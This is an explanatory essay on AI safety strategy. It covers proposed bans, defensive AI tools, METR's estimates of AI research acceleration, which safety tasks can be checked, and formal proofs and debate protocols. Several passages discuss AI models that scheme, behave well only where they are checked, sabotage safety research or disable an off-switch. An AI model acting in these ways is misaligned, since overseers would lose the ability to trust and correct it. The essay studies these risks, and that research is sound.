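Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on tools to stop dangerous AI, but they also oppose building general AI for that purpose. Although a company could read Yudkowsky's four premises as a reason to build a very powerful AI before anyone else does, he and Soares think nobody knows how to make such a system safe. They want an international ban on frontier AI development. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they call for monitoring and strict enforcement, and cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents for checking compliance. They have also published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

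In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers set out a similar plan to limit training, track AI chips and stop dangerous research. They concede that "there is not yet political will" for it. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. He was the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

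This plan is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2022 list, where he wrote that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI. He argued that restraint by the most powerful actors would only buy time unless both hardware and software progress halted worldwide. The treaty aims to bring about that halt. If it succeeded, governments would have done what a pivotal act is supposed to do, and without a superhuman AI. The third premise would then be false as a general claim about what it takes to stop everyone. Tools still would not stop anyone by themselves, although they could help inspectors find hidden chips.

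Yudkowsky and Soares would disagree less with Aguirre if a ban were in place. He also wants a ban, but he would permit far more capable systems than they would. Their objection applies most strongly to Drexler's hope that security services could protect a world in which anyone may build agents. Some people who share their view would even consider letting narrow AI help make humans smarter during a halt, so that humans could solve alignment themselves, if a treaty could allow this without opening enormous loopholes.

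## The case for aiming general models at defense first

Aguirre would cap AI development, and Yudkowsky and Soares would halt it. The third camp doubts that governments will do either in time. It expects companies to keep building more general models, so it focuses on which uses of those models will come first. A model that helps people design viruses is much less dangerous if DNA suppliers already screen their orders and hospitals can already recognize an unfamiliar infection.

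### The order in which tools arrive

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the research nonprofit Forethought, argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people can influence this order. They describe three clusters of AI applications that they consider most promising for reducing existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

Epistemic tools would improve judgment. They include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and assistants that help leaders make sense of a fast-moving crisis. Coordination tools would help rivals cooperate, for example by searching for a deal that suits every party, or by inspecting a weapons site without revealing the owner's other secrets. Risk-targeted tools would deal with particular dangers through automated safety research, stronger information security and surveillance for new pathogens. Vaintrob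 and Cotton-Barratt warn that a small group could use coordination tools to hold on to power, and that a government able to commit itself to carrying out a threat could use that ability for extortion.

Proponents of this approach do not expect it to bring any tool forward by decades, since companies usually build profitable applications soon after they become possible. Extra effort might gain only weeks or months on those, but perhaps years on tools that few customers would pay for. Even a few months could matter. For example, if AI will let an amateur make a dangerous virus 24 months from now and adequate screening is 27 months away, speeding up the screening by four months would put it in place a month before the danger instead of three months after.

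Forethought suggests four ways to gain that time. One is to collect training data and devise ways of grading results, because a model can practice a task on its own once a computer can score its attempts. Another is to build scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. Advocates can also persuade companies and governments to devote more computing power to protective uses, which will matter more as AI does more of the research. The last way is to remove obstacles unrelated to AI, for instance by designing a better interface or preparing a health agency to adopt a tool quickly.

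Most of this work takes a general model as given and makes it better at one job, so it is a plan for using general models for bounded purposes. Defenders benefit from every advance in general models, but they have to wait for those advances. Attackers may get access to the same models, so any lead defenders have over them must come from preparation.

### Differential development and d/acc

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the underlying idea "differential technological development" in 2002. He proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protection comes first. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version he called d/acc, or defensive acceleration. The "d" also stands for decentralized and democratic. Buterin worries about authoritarian governments as well as pandemics and AI, so a defense that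 required one authority to watch everybody would fit poorly with his program.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt cover only the half of this program that involves speeding technologies up. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains that almost everyone welcomes a faster vaccine or a better forecast, while trying to delay a technology antagonizes the people building it. Speeding up a technology is also easier to do alone. A group that wants better pathogen screening can build it, but if the group persuades one company to drop a dangerous product, another company can make it instead.

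By the second argument, defensive work is practical because nobody needs permission to build a remedy. Relying on it alone is risky, however, because people can also build something dangerous without permission, and a program that only speeds up work on remedies can do nothing about a danger that has none.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also consider promoting safer kinds of AI, which is closer to what Aguirre wants. Developers might, for example, use a language model inside scaffolding that makes its steps visible, rather than an agent trained as a single opaque system. Such choices could have lasting effects because later systems build on earlier ones. But it would be expensive to compete with the designs that rich companies favor, and success might speed up AI development as a whole.

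### A race between two loops

Carlsmith focuses more narrowly than Buterin, on keeping AI systems from taking control. He describes a race between two feedback loops. In the first, AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable, and the improved AI speeds up that research further. In the second, people use AI they can already control to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable AI to improve safety again.

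The second loop can win by outpacing the first or by restraining it. AI could help researchers find better safety methods and harden the world's software, and it could help governments judge risks and verify agreements to slow down. But if restraint stops AI from becoming more capable, safety researchers won't get better AI to work with.

Carlsmith's hopes rest largely on what he calls the "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems can radically improve safety but have no realistic way to disempower humanity. The range depends on precautions as well as on the models. Better computer security, which AI could help build, would remove some of the ways an AI system could take power and so extend the range to more capable systems. The range may also differ by task. A model might be good enough to help negotiate a treaty well before it can do alignment research.

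This is a reason to slow down at a particular time. A pause before the range gives human researchers more time, and a pause inside it also gives them help from very capable AI. But models inside the range are closer to being dangerous, and they may be able to advance AI quickly if someone uses them for that. Carlsmith himself says that people invite skepticism when they race toward danger and promise to stop at the last second. Earlier restraint might also make later restraint easier by giving governments practice and building the institutions they would need.

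Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that the range does not exist, or that companies will pass through it too fast to use it. People may also fail to recognize good safety work, and an AI that wants power may sabotage safety research while doing its other work well. Some critics go further and agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that people must solve alignment first. Carlsmith replies that it would be foolish to give up on the most powerful available source of help before seriously trying to use it. That is a good argument for trying, but it does not justify assuming that the attempt will succeed.

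Another objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that the two loops describe a single developer. One company's safety work may keep up with its own models while a less careful company loses control of a weaker model. The strategy therefore needs defenses that protect everyone, or safety methods that spread to competitors.

### Speeding up AI by accident

Accelerating defensive applications may also accelerate AI itself. Forethought argues that this risk depends on the application. A negotiation tool contributes little to AI research. It might attract some investment to the field, but it would also draw talented people away from building more capable models, so its net effect is probably tiny. Automated research could accelerate AI more, because methods developed for one field can help automate another. In that case, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would weigh the benefit of having the application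 sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if AI advanced more slowly.

This is a sensible test, but it gives the least guidance for automated alignment research, the application Carlsmith considers most important. An automated alignment researcher would need many of the same skills as an automated capabilities researcher, so a company that built the first would have much of what it needed to build the second.

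The opposite worry is that the effort will make no difference. Companies might have built the same tool anyway, or a new generation of AI might make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend choosing work that the market neglects or that AI will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments limited by how fast living cells work. Good datasets should also outlast scaffolding built for one model.

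### Barak's doubts about a gap

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, objects to the idea of building an expert AI researcher, having it solve alignment, and only then releasing powerful agents. In Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he predicts there will be no clear gap between those steps. AI is much better at some tasks than at others, industries adopt it at different speeds, and many companies in many countries are developing it at once. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, he expects AI to be in use where it could do great harm. Events so far fit this prediction, since programmers and security teams were already using agents while OpenAI's automated researcher was still at the level of an intern.

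Barak also doubts that there is a single brilliant insight for an AI researcher to discover. He expects safety to require many layers of protection, as computer security does, and some of them take years to put in place. In 1996, experts knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method of computing digital fingerprints for files. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020. An AI that found every software flaw would help little if the software's owners had no secure way to receive updates.

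These objections count heavily against a plan like Superalignment, which put an automated researcher first. They count less against Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, who want people to prepare institutions in advance and need only a change in the order of particular tools. Carlsmith is in between because he expects safety to come from a very large number of separate improvements, which does not require a single insight but does require the useful range to last long enough for people to make them.

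### How long the useful range may last

The best evidence on the speed of the first loop comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

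The estimate is based partly on an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it.

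*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot examine METR's reasons because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

For progress to double, researchers have to work much more than twice as fast, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose that better algorithms and larger training runs each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and training runs still contribute one, algorithms have to contribute three. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery depends on the square root of labor multiplied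 by the square root of computing power for experiments. With that computing power fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labor.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a speed-up of four to nine times, and perhaps ten today because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve times. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this assumes that the acceleration keeps compounding.

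At this pace, AI would pass through the range Carlsmith describes more quickly. If the range covered two years of progress at the old rate, it would last about a year at 1.9 times that rate. METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3, which would make it about 18 months, or near 3, which would make it eight months. Safety research might speed up just as much, but METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and much of alignment research is not well specified. Faster AI would not speed up building a vaccine factory or installing a software update nearly as much, so such preparations have to start earlier as AI progress accelerates.

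It may also be hard to tell when a company is leaving the range. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Who gets the computing power

Barak would have companies always devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety, instead of setting aside a period for it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that Anthropic put its share at about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. The company cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the figure understates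 the effort. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion. Nobody outside the company can tell from the available figures whether its second loop is keeping up with its first.

Companies could also make the useful range last longer by putting less computing power into the first loop. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all the computing power they use and publish how much goes to capabilities research. In their example, a company cuts that share from 66 percent to 20 percent and uses 51 percent to serve customers. Dean and Larsen concede that basic logging would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think further auditing could limit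 the error to about 6 percent. Auditors would still have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research, which will often be difficult because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

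## Sorting safety tasks by checkability, breadth and autonomy

The three camps disagree about how much safety work people can give to AI systems and how general those systems have to be. Three measures help to settle this for a given task. Checkability is how reliably and easily people can check the result, breadth is how many kinds of knowledge the task draws on, and autonomy is how long a system must act without a person deciding anything.

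Aguirre's three properties describe AI systems, whereas these measures describe jobs, which often require much less than the systems doing them have to offer.

### Why the measures matter

A Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI learns such tasks most easily. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to high scores, so the attempts have to be scored. This works best when everyone agrees on what a good answer is and a computer can check many answers at once, each within seconds. The score should also track quality closely and rank answers instead of just passing or failing them. New diets are the opposite of Sudoku, since anyone can propose one in a moment but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

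Checking also catches errors after training. A company can throw away a thousand bad proofs and keep the good one, so it can use a model that is usually wrong. People can often make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Wei gives the example of writing test cases for a program, which takes effort but lets people check any number of attempts.

A check also has to be safe to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, points out that the most direct test is often the most dangerous. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while the safer test in a petri dish may be misleading. A company can usually use benchmark scores or profits to tell whether its AI has become more capable, with little danger from the measurement itself. Releasing a superintelligence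 to test whether an alignment method works would be too dangerous.

A task's breadth determines whether a narrow model can hold the knowledge it requires. A model trained on proteins can learn most of what it needs to predict their shapes. A model that could negotiate a treaty on AI chips would be hard to call narrow, because it would have to understand law, chip manufacturing, espionage and the domestic politics of several countries.

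The autonomy a task requires determines whether it needs an agent. Autonomy here means how long a system must make decisions with outside consequences before a person can review them. A theorem prover may run unattended for a day, but it needs little autonomy in this sense because its proof has no effect until someone uses it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also treats autonomy and generality as separate properties, and it grades autonomy on six levels, from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that does everything without oversight.

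The autonomy people give an AI system is a poor guide to how much a task needs. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's coding agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic concluded that the models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. Time is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so looks less autonomous.

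### Carlsmith's division of alignment research

Checkability varies a great deal within alignment research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides the work by how people evaluate it.

In what he calls "number go up" work, researchers try to improve a clear metric, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. Much of the research that makes AI more capable is like this. Alignment researchers can sometimes work the same way, for instance by measuring how often a model cheats on its tasks and training it to cheat less. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by a researcher at Anthropic, describes a more elaborate measure, in which one AI agent puts a model in an invented situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model then scores how it behaved. The essay calls this measure very imperfect, but the best available.

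No single number measures success in "normal science", so scientists judge whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of making these judgments in fields like physics and biology, because experiments expose bad ideas and mathematicians can check each other's work. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, including an experiment in which training models on insecure code made them notably misaligned. Such research has some advantages over biology, since researchers can repeat experiments at the speed of a computer and examine and alter any part of a model.

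In conceptual research, people have to evaluate ideas by thinking and arguing about them. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and futurism. Examples in alignment include identifying new threats, designing overall strategies and writing safety cases. He considers people's record in such research fairly weak, since their disagreements are widespread and rarely end. The category depends on how people can check an idea. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

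In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a commenter objects that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. Carlsmith's definition allows for this, but the objection points to a practical difficulty, because a model that learns only from experimental results may get good at running experiments without learning to check whether they measure the right thing.

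Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. A physicist could check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by evaluating its claims, while someone who knows no physics could look at the authors' reputations and at who reviewed the book. Most judgments combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unlikely to have invented such a good story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, because a superintelligence could more easily have invented it.

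Judging the process behind an AI's work means predicting how the AI will behave on tasks that people cannot check. Suppose researchers can check answers to easy and medium physics problems but not to hard ones. They could train a model on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones for evidence of how it would do on the hard ones. This fails if the model deliberately behaves well only where people can check.

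Checkable tasks have a large safety advantage. If a proof checker accepts a proof of the right statement, it doesn't matter whether the system that wrote the proof was honest. When people cannot judge the output, they have to trust the system, and for that they need evidence about the system itself.

Carlsmith hopes that AI can first do a lot of empirical research, and that this research will improve methods for checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

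### Ten tasks

The ratings below are this reference's judgment, and nobody has measured them. Low autonomy means a person can review the result before anyone acts on it. Medium means the system has to take some consequential actions between reviews, and high would mean it has to keep acting for days as circumstances change.

| Task | Checkability | Breadth | Autonomy | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
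| Proving a stated lemma | High | Narrow | Low | Narrow model |
| Verifying a parser | High, given a specification | Narrow | Low | Narrow model |
| Finding a memory bug | High for a reported bug | Medium | Low | Narrow model or bounded use |
| Designing an antibody | Medium | Narrow | Low | Narrow model |
| Screening a DNA order | Medium | Medium | Medium | Narrow model, with people handling doubtful orders |
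| Labeling a model's internal features | Medium | Wide | Low | Bounded use |
| Forecasting a chip-export decision | Medium | Wide | Low | Bounded use |
| Deploying a patch across hospitals | Medium | Wide | Medium | Bounded use, with people approving each stage |
| Judging whether a model is scheming | Low | Wide | Low | People, with AI gathering evidence |
| Negotiating a treaty | Low | Wide | Low | People, with AI preparing options |

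Once someone has stated a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm each step of its proof. A proof checker can also confirm that a parser, the part of a program that breaks incoming data into usable pieces, meets its specification, but a person still has to decide whether the specification requires the right things. Memory bugs let a program read or write parts of a computer's memory that it shouldn't. A tool that finds one can supply an input that crashes the program, which is convincing evidence, but failing to find one doesn't show that the program is safe. Finding memory bugs requires medium breadth because subtle ones often depend on what the surrounding software is for.

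Designing an antibody requires a lot of knowledge about proteins and little about anything else. A laboratory can measure whether the antibody attaches to its target, but this is much slower than checking a proof and doesn't show that the antibody is safe for patients. Screening a DNA order is easy when the sequence closely matches a known danger, but much harder when the sequence is new or disguised. Making the organism to find out would create the danger that screening is meant to prevent. Judging whether a customer has a good reason to order something also takes a different kind of knowledge. Screening involves medium autonomy because a supplier would presumably ship most orders without human review.

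A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that seems to represent something, such as a city or an insult. Researchers can test a feature's label by using it to predict which texts will activate the feature, although a label that works on common texts may fail on rare ones. Labeling features is a broad task because a feature can represent anything the model has learned about. Forecasting whether a government will restrict chip exports is also a broad task. Each forecast can eventually be checked, but one outcome is much weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than a long record, since an event with a 70 percent chance often doesn't happen. Carlsmith also expects AI work on forecasting and cybersecurity to be easier to evaluate than conceptual alignment research.

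A hospital administrator can see whether a patch is installed and whether the scanners still work, but patients may suffer if the scanners fail. Installing the patch safely requires knowledge of medical devices, staff schedules and suppliers' contracts as well as software. A person can approve the work at each hospital, though probably not every step on every machine. When Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million actions by AI agents, installing fixes on working web applications averaged 4.8 out of 10 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk, and the risk score was among the higher ones. The risk would probably be higher in a hospital.

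A scheming model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. If it schemes well, it may pass the same tests as an honest model, and the most direct test would be to give it a real opportunity to do serious harm. It may take decades to learn whether a treaty's terms were good, and nobody will ever see how a different treaty would have worked. Assessing models for scheming and assessing treaty terms both need little autonomy because officials make the decisions and can take their time.

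None of the ten tasks needs high autonomy, but the list is short and omits some tasks that do, such as responding to a cyberattack that unfolds in seconds. For most of the ten, there would be pressure to use agents only because having people review so much work is expensive, as Branwen predicted. Breadth is a much better reason than autonomy for using a general model.

The alignment researcher David Demitri Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts tasks in a similar way. Two of his five criteria are how easily a result can be verified and how many fields a task combines. The others are how precisely the task is specified, how quickly feedback arrives and how much training data exists. He puts proving a lemma with a clear strategy among the tasks that AI will soon do almost entirely, and interpreting a feature in the next, more open-ended group. Working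 out what evidence would show that a model is not scheming comes later, and assessing how far to trust a model comes last. His ordering agrees well with the table, but this is weak confirmation because both rest on similar reasoning rather than measurements. His training data criterion is a useful addition, because without data even a narrow, checkable task may be out of reach unless the check is fast enough for a model to learn from its own attempts.

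### When the parts are easier than the whole

A broad task often contains smaller ones that people can check. Treaty negotiators could have one tool count chips in satellite images of data centers and another look for contradictions in the draft. Somebody still has to put the parts together, so splitting a task finely does not necessarily make all of it suitable for narrow tools.

Checking that individual results support an overall conclusion is easy in mathematics, because a proof checker can also confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem. It is much harder with evidence about AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that produces ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. Together the papers look very convincing, but if all ten rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do,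 and that theory is wrong, they may all fail at once. Every paper could be correct within its stated uncertainty while the overall conclusion is far too confident.

Suppose a model is scheming and each of ten tests has a 50 percent chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the tests share a false assumption that makes them all useless, the chance that all ten miss it rises to about 10 percent. Adding more tests of the same kind would barely reduce it.

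People could ask an AI to pick the few most important papers, but then they would have to trust its choice. They could also split the assessment into smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the next real model. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these questions still require judgment and that experts may disagree about them. Splitting the assessment helps only to the extent that people can answer the smaller questions more reliably than the large one.

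This conflicts with the more optimistic view, which Africa attributes to Carlsmith, that independent lines of evidence could make a safety case reasonably easy to verify. Carlsmith acknowledges that combining the evidence is at least partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues have the stronger argument as long as the same few models do most of the research, since systems with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes.

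The checkable parts may not separate cleanly from the rest. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* argues that an AI makes dozens of judgment calls while writing a single codebase, including what to plot and which odd results to mention. Tests of the code would not catch a bad choice about what to leave out.

It is therefore sensible to rate joining the parts as a separate task. The overall task is only as checkable as the necessary step that is hardest to check, which is usually the last step when judging whether a model is scheming.

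### What would show the sorting to be wrong

If the table is right, developers should be able to build good narrow models for the tasks it rates as checkable and narrow. A well-funded attempt to train a model only on formal proofs would be a fair test. If that model were much worse at proving lemmas than a general model that cost no more, proving lemmas would be a broader task than it looks.

The low ratings for checkability matter only if models that get good at checkable tasks don't also gain good judgment about everything else. Africa considers the possibility that research taste is just reasoning, in which case models might acquire it suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on research finished after their training data ends, so that the answers are known but the models have not seen them. If models trained only on checkable tasks could judge as well as leading experts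 which conclusions would hold up, low checkability would be a much weaker reason to leave the decision to people. New ways of checking would also change the ratings in the table, and Africa expects them to speed up the hardest kinds of alignment work more than anything else would.

The autonomy ratings would be too low if attackers regularly broke into hospitals while patches were waiting for someone's approval. A dozen specialists from different fields could easily test how far the ratings depend on the rater by rating the same ten tasks separately. If they disagreed about most of the tasks, the measures would need sharper definitions before anyone used them to decide what to build.

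## Whether mathematical AI can advance alignment theory

Proving a stated lemma is the easiest of the ten tasks to check, and AI became very good at it during 2026. If researchers could state the main questions of alignment as theorems to prove, they could give them to an untrusted prover and still rely on the answers. How much this would help depends on how many alignment questions people can state precisely and whether the precise versions describe real AI systems.

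### How a prover and a proof checker work together

For example, to have an AI prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person first writes the claim in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, where every term has an exact definition. An AI prover then proposes a proof that writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, so that their sum is 2(m + n). Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier theorems. If the prover wrote 2mn instead, the kernel would reject the step, and the prover could use the error message to try again.

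For a harder theorem, the prover searches a library for useful earlier results and splits the problem into lemmas. It may fail thousands of times. Developers can also use the kernel's pass-or-fail results as the score in reinforcement learning to improve the prover's later proposals. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describe a division of labor in which a human sets the target, AI helps with the search, and only the kernel checks the proof.

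The prover can be careless or even malicious, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. People still have to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to inspect, and the statement being proved. The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. An AI might quietly add an assumption that makes the statement easier to prove. A theorem can also be sound but empty if nothing satisfies its assumptions, according to a course at VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi. For example, a proof that every AI system meeting ten conditions is safe would be worthless if no system could meet all ten.

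### AI mathematics by December 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 were counterexamples, so AI can do more than find them.

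Six weeks before Alpöge's proof, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27 percent. A typical result took about three hours of computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

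One of the proofs settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*, a post on *Shtetl-Optimized*, that almost no human understood it at first. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for much of her career and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. In an update, Aaronson says that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them to do many new things. Understanding also matters in alignment because researchers who don't know why a method works will struggle to judge whether it will work on the next model.

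General models produced these results. An earlier batch of ten proofs came from what OpenAI called an internal version of "our next major model" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The results are therefore evidence about bounded use of general models, and they do not show whether a narrow prover trained at similar cost could match them. A company could still run a general model in a container and let out only proofs.

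### Alignment questions that are already mathematics

Alignment includes enough mathematics to fill a graduate course. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* covers topics from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which limits how a group can combine its members' preferences, to the off-switch game. In that game, an AI system can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off.

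Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves that an agent will be corrigible in a version of the off-switch game if it strictly ranks five goals, from highest to lowest priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch within their reach, telling the truth, limiting its side effects, and doing its task. Under this ranking, no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. But the theorem applies to an agent that already has these goals, and developers do not know how to reliably give a neural network a chosen set of goals.

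The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, works on heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof. For example, one can estimate that a number near one million has about a 1 in 14 chance of being prime. ARC wants to estimate a neural network's behavior in a similar way, by analyzing its internal calculations instead of running it many times. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have a 0.1 percent chance of catching it, while a good enough analysis might reveal the risk directly. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* gives ARC's current goal as predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as those from sampling.

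Christiano's "no-coincidence principle" underlies this work. It is roughly the idea that a very surprising pattern in a calculation always has an explanation. In *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*, Aaronson lists it among the areas where his field could help, along with guarantees about how models behave on inputs unlike their training data.

Singular learning theory studies how the geometry of a network's possible parameter values affects what the network learns and when its behavior changes during training. Resolution, a new nonprofit that plans to automate much of its work on alignment theory, thinks singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but not what behavior to aim for. It hopes to use methods such as debate to determine what behavior to aim for.

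### How debate could help a weak judge

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. They proved that a polynomial-time judge watching optimal debaters can decide any problem in PSPACE.

A polynomial-time judge does an amount of work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of feasible work. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Almost all computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the class of problems the judge could solve without help.

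The proof uses the fact that every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a statement about variables that are each 0 or 1. One example is "There is an x such that, for every y, x equals y." Alice argues that the statement is true and chooses the "there is" variables. Bob argues that it is false and chooses the "for every" variables. They choose in the order in which the variables appear, and the judge checks the result. This statement is false, and Bob wins by giving y the value that Alice didn't give x. The reversed statement, "For every y, there is an x such that x equals y," is true, and Alice wins because Bob has to choose first and she can copy his choice.

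With 100 variables, there are about 10^30 combinations, but the judge has to check only the one the debaters reach. The judge can rely on the outcome because each debater would have exploited any mistake by the other.

This requires optimal debaters, who find a winning move whenever there is one, which may mean searching through an astronomical number of possibilities. The judge must also make no mistake in the final check, and training must produce debaters who play this well. Resolution points out that debate is useless if the safe outcome exists in theory but practical training cannot reach it. Irving, now Resolution's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that current models manage only a couple of turns of such an argument before their accuracy decays.

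### When neither debater can find the flaw

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to test debate on people. Pairs of debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules but got stuck on another. A dishonest debater could win with a complicated argument that contained a mistake neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw, and the dishonest one would reply that a real flaw should be easy to point out.

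Such obfuscated arguments do not contradict the 2018 theorem, because an optimal Bob would find the flaw, though a real one may not. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and Bob has to choose one to attack. If they all look equally plausible to him, he has a 1 percent chance of choosing the false one.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025), Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, but Bob, now the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim in the same way.

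Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. He can give each of the 100 subclaims a probability of 99 percent. If he treats them as independent, the whole argument then has a probability of only 37 percent. If exactly one subclaim is false and Alice can't tell which, 99 percent is a fair estimate for each, and she gains nothing by challenging any of these estimates.

The protocol lets an honest debater win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent, but only under a stability assumption, which is roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities. The 100-step argument violates this assumption, because raising each step's probability from 99 to 99.9 percent would raise the overall probability from 37 to 90 percent. An honest Alice with a correct but delicate argument might therefore fail to convince anyone. An honest Bob could still defeat an incorrect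 argument, so the protocol becomes less useful when the assumption fails, but not less safe.

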